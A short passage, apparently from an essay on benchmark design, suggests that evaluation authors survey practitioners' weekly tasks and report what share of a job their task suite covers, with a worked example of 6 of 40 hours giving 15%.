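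Authors can also publish what they left out. Before writing templates, they could ask a few practitioners to list the tasks in a typical week, note how long each takes, and mark those that meet the five conditions. If the marked tasks fill 6 hours of a 40-hour week, the suite covers at most 15% of the job by time. Readers would then know how much of the work still needs long-form tasks, expert graders or a trial in the workplace.
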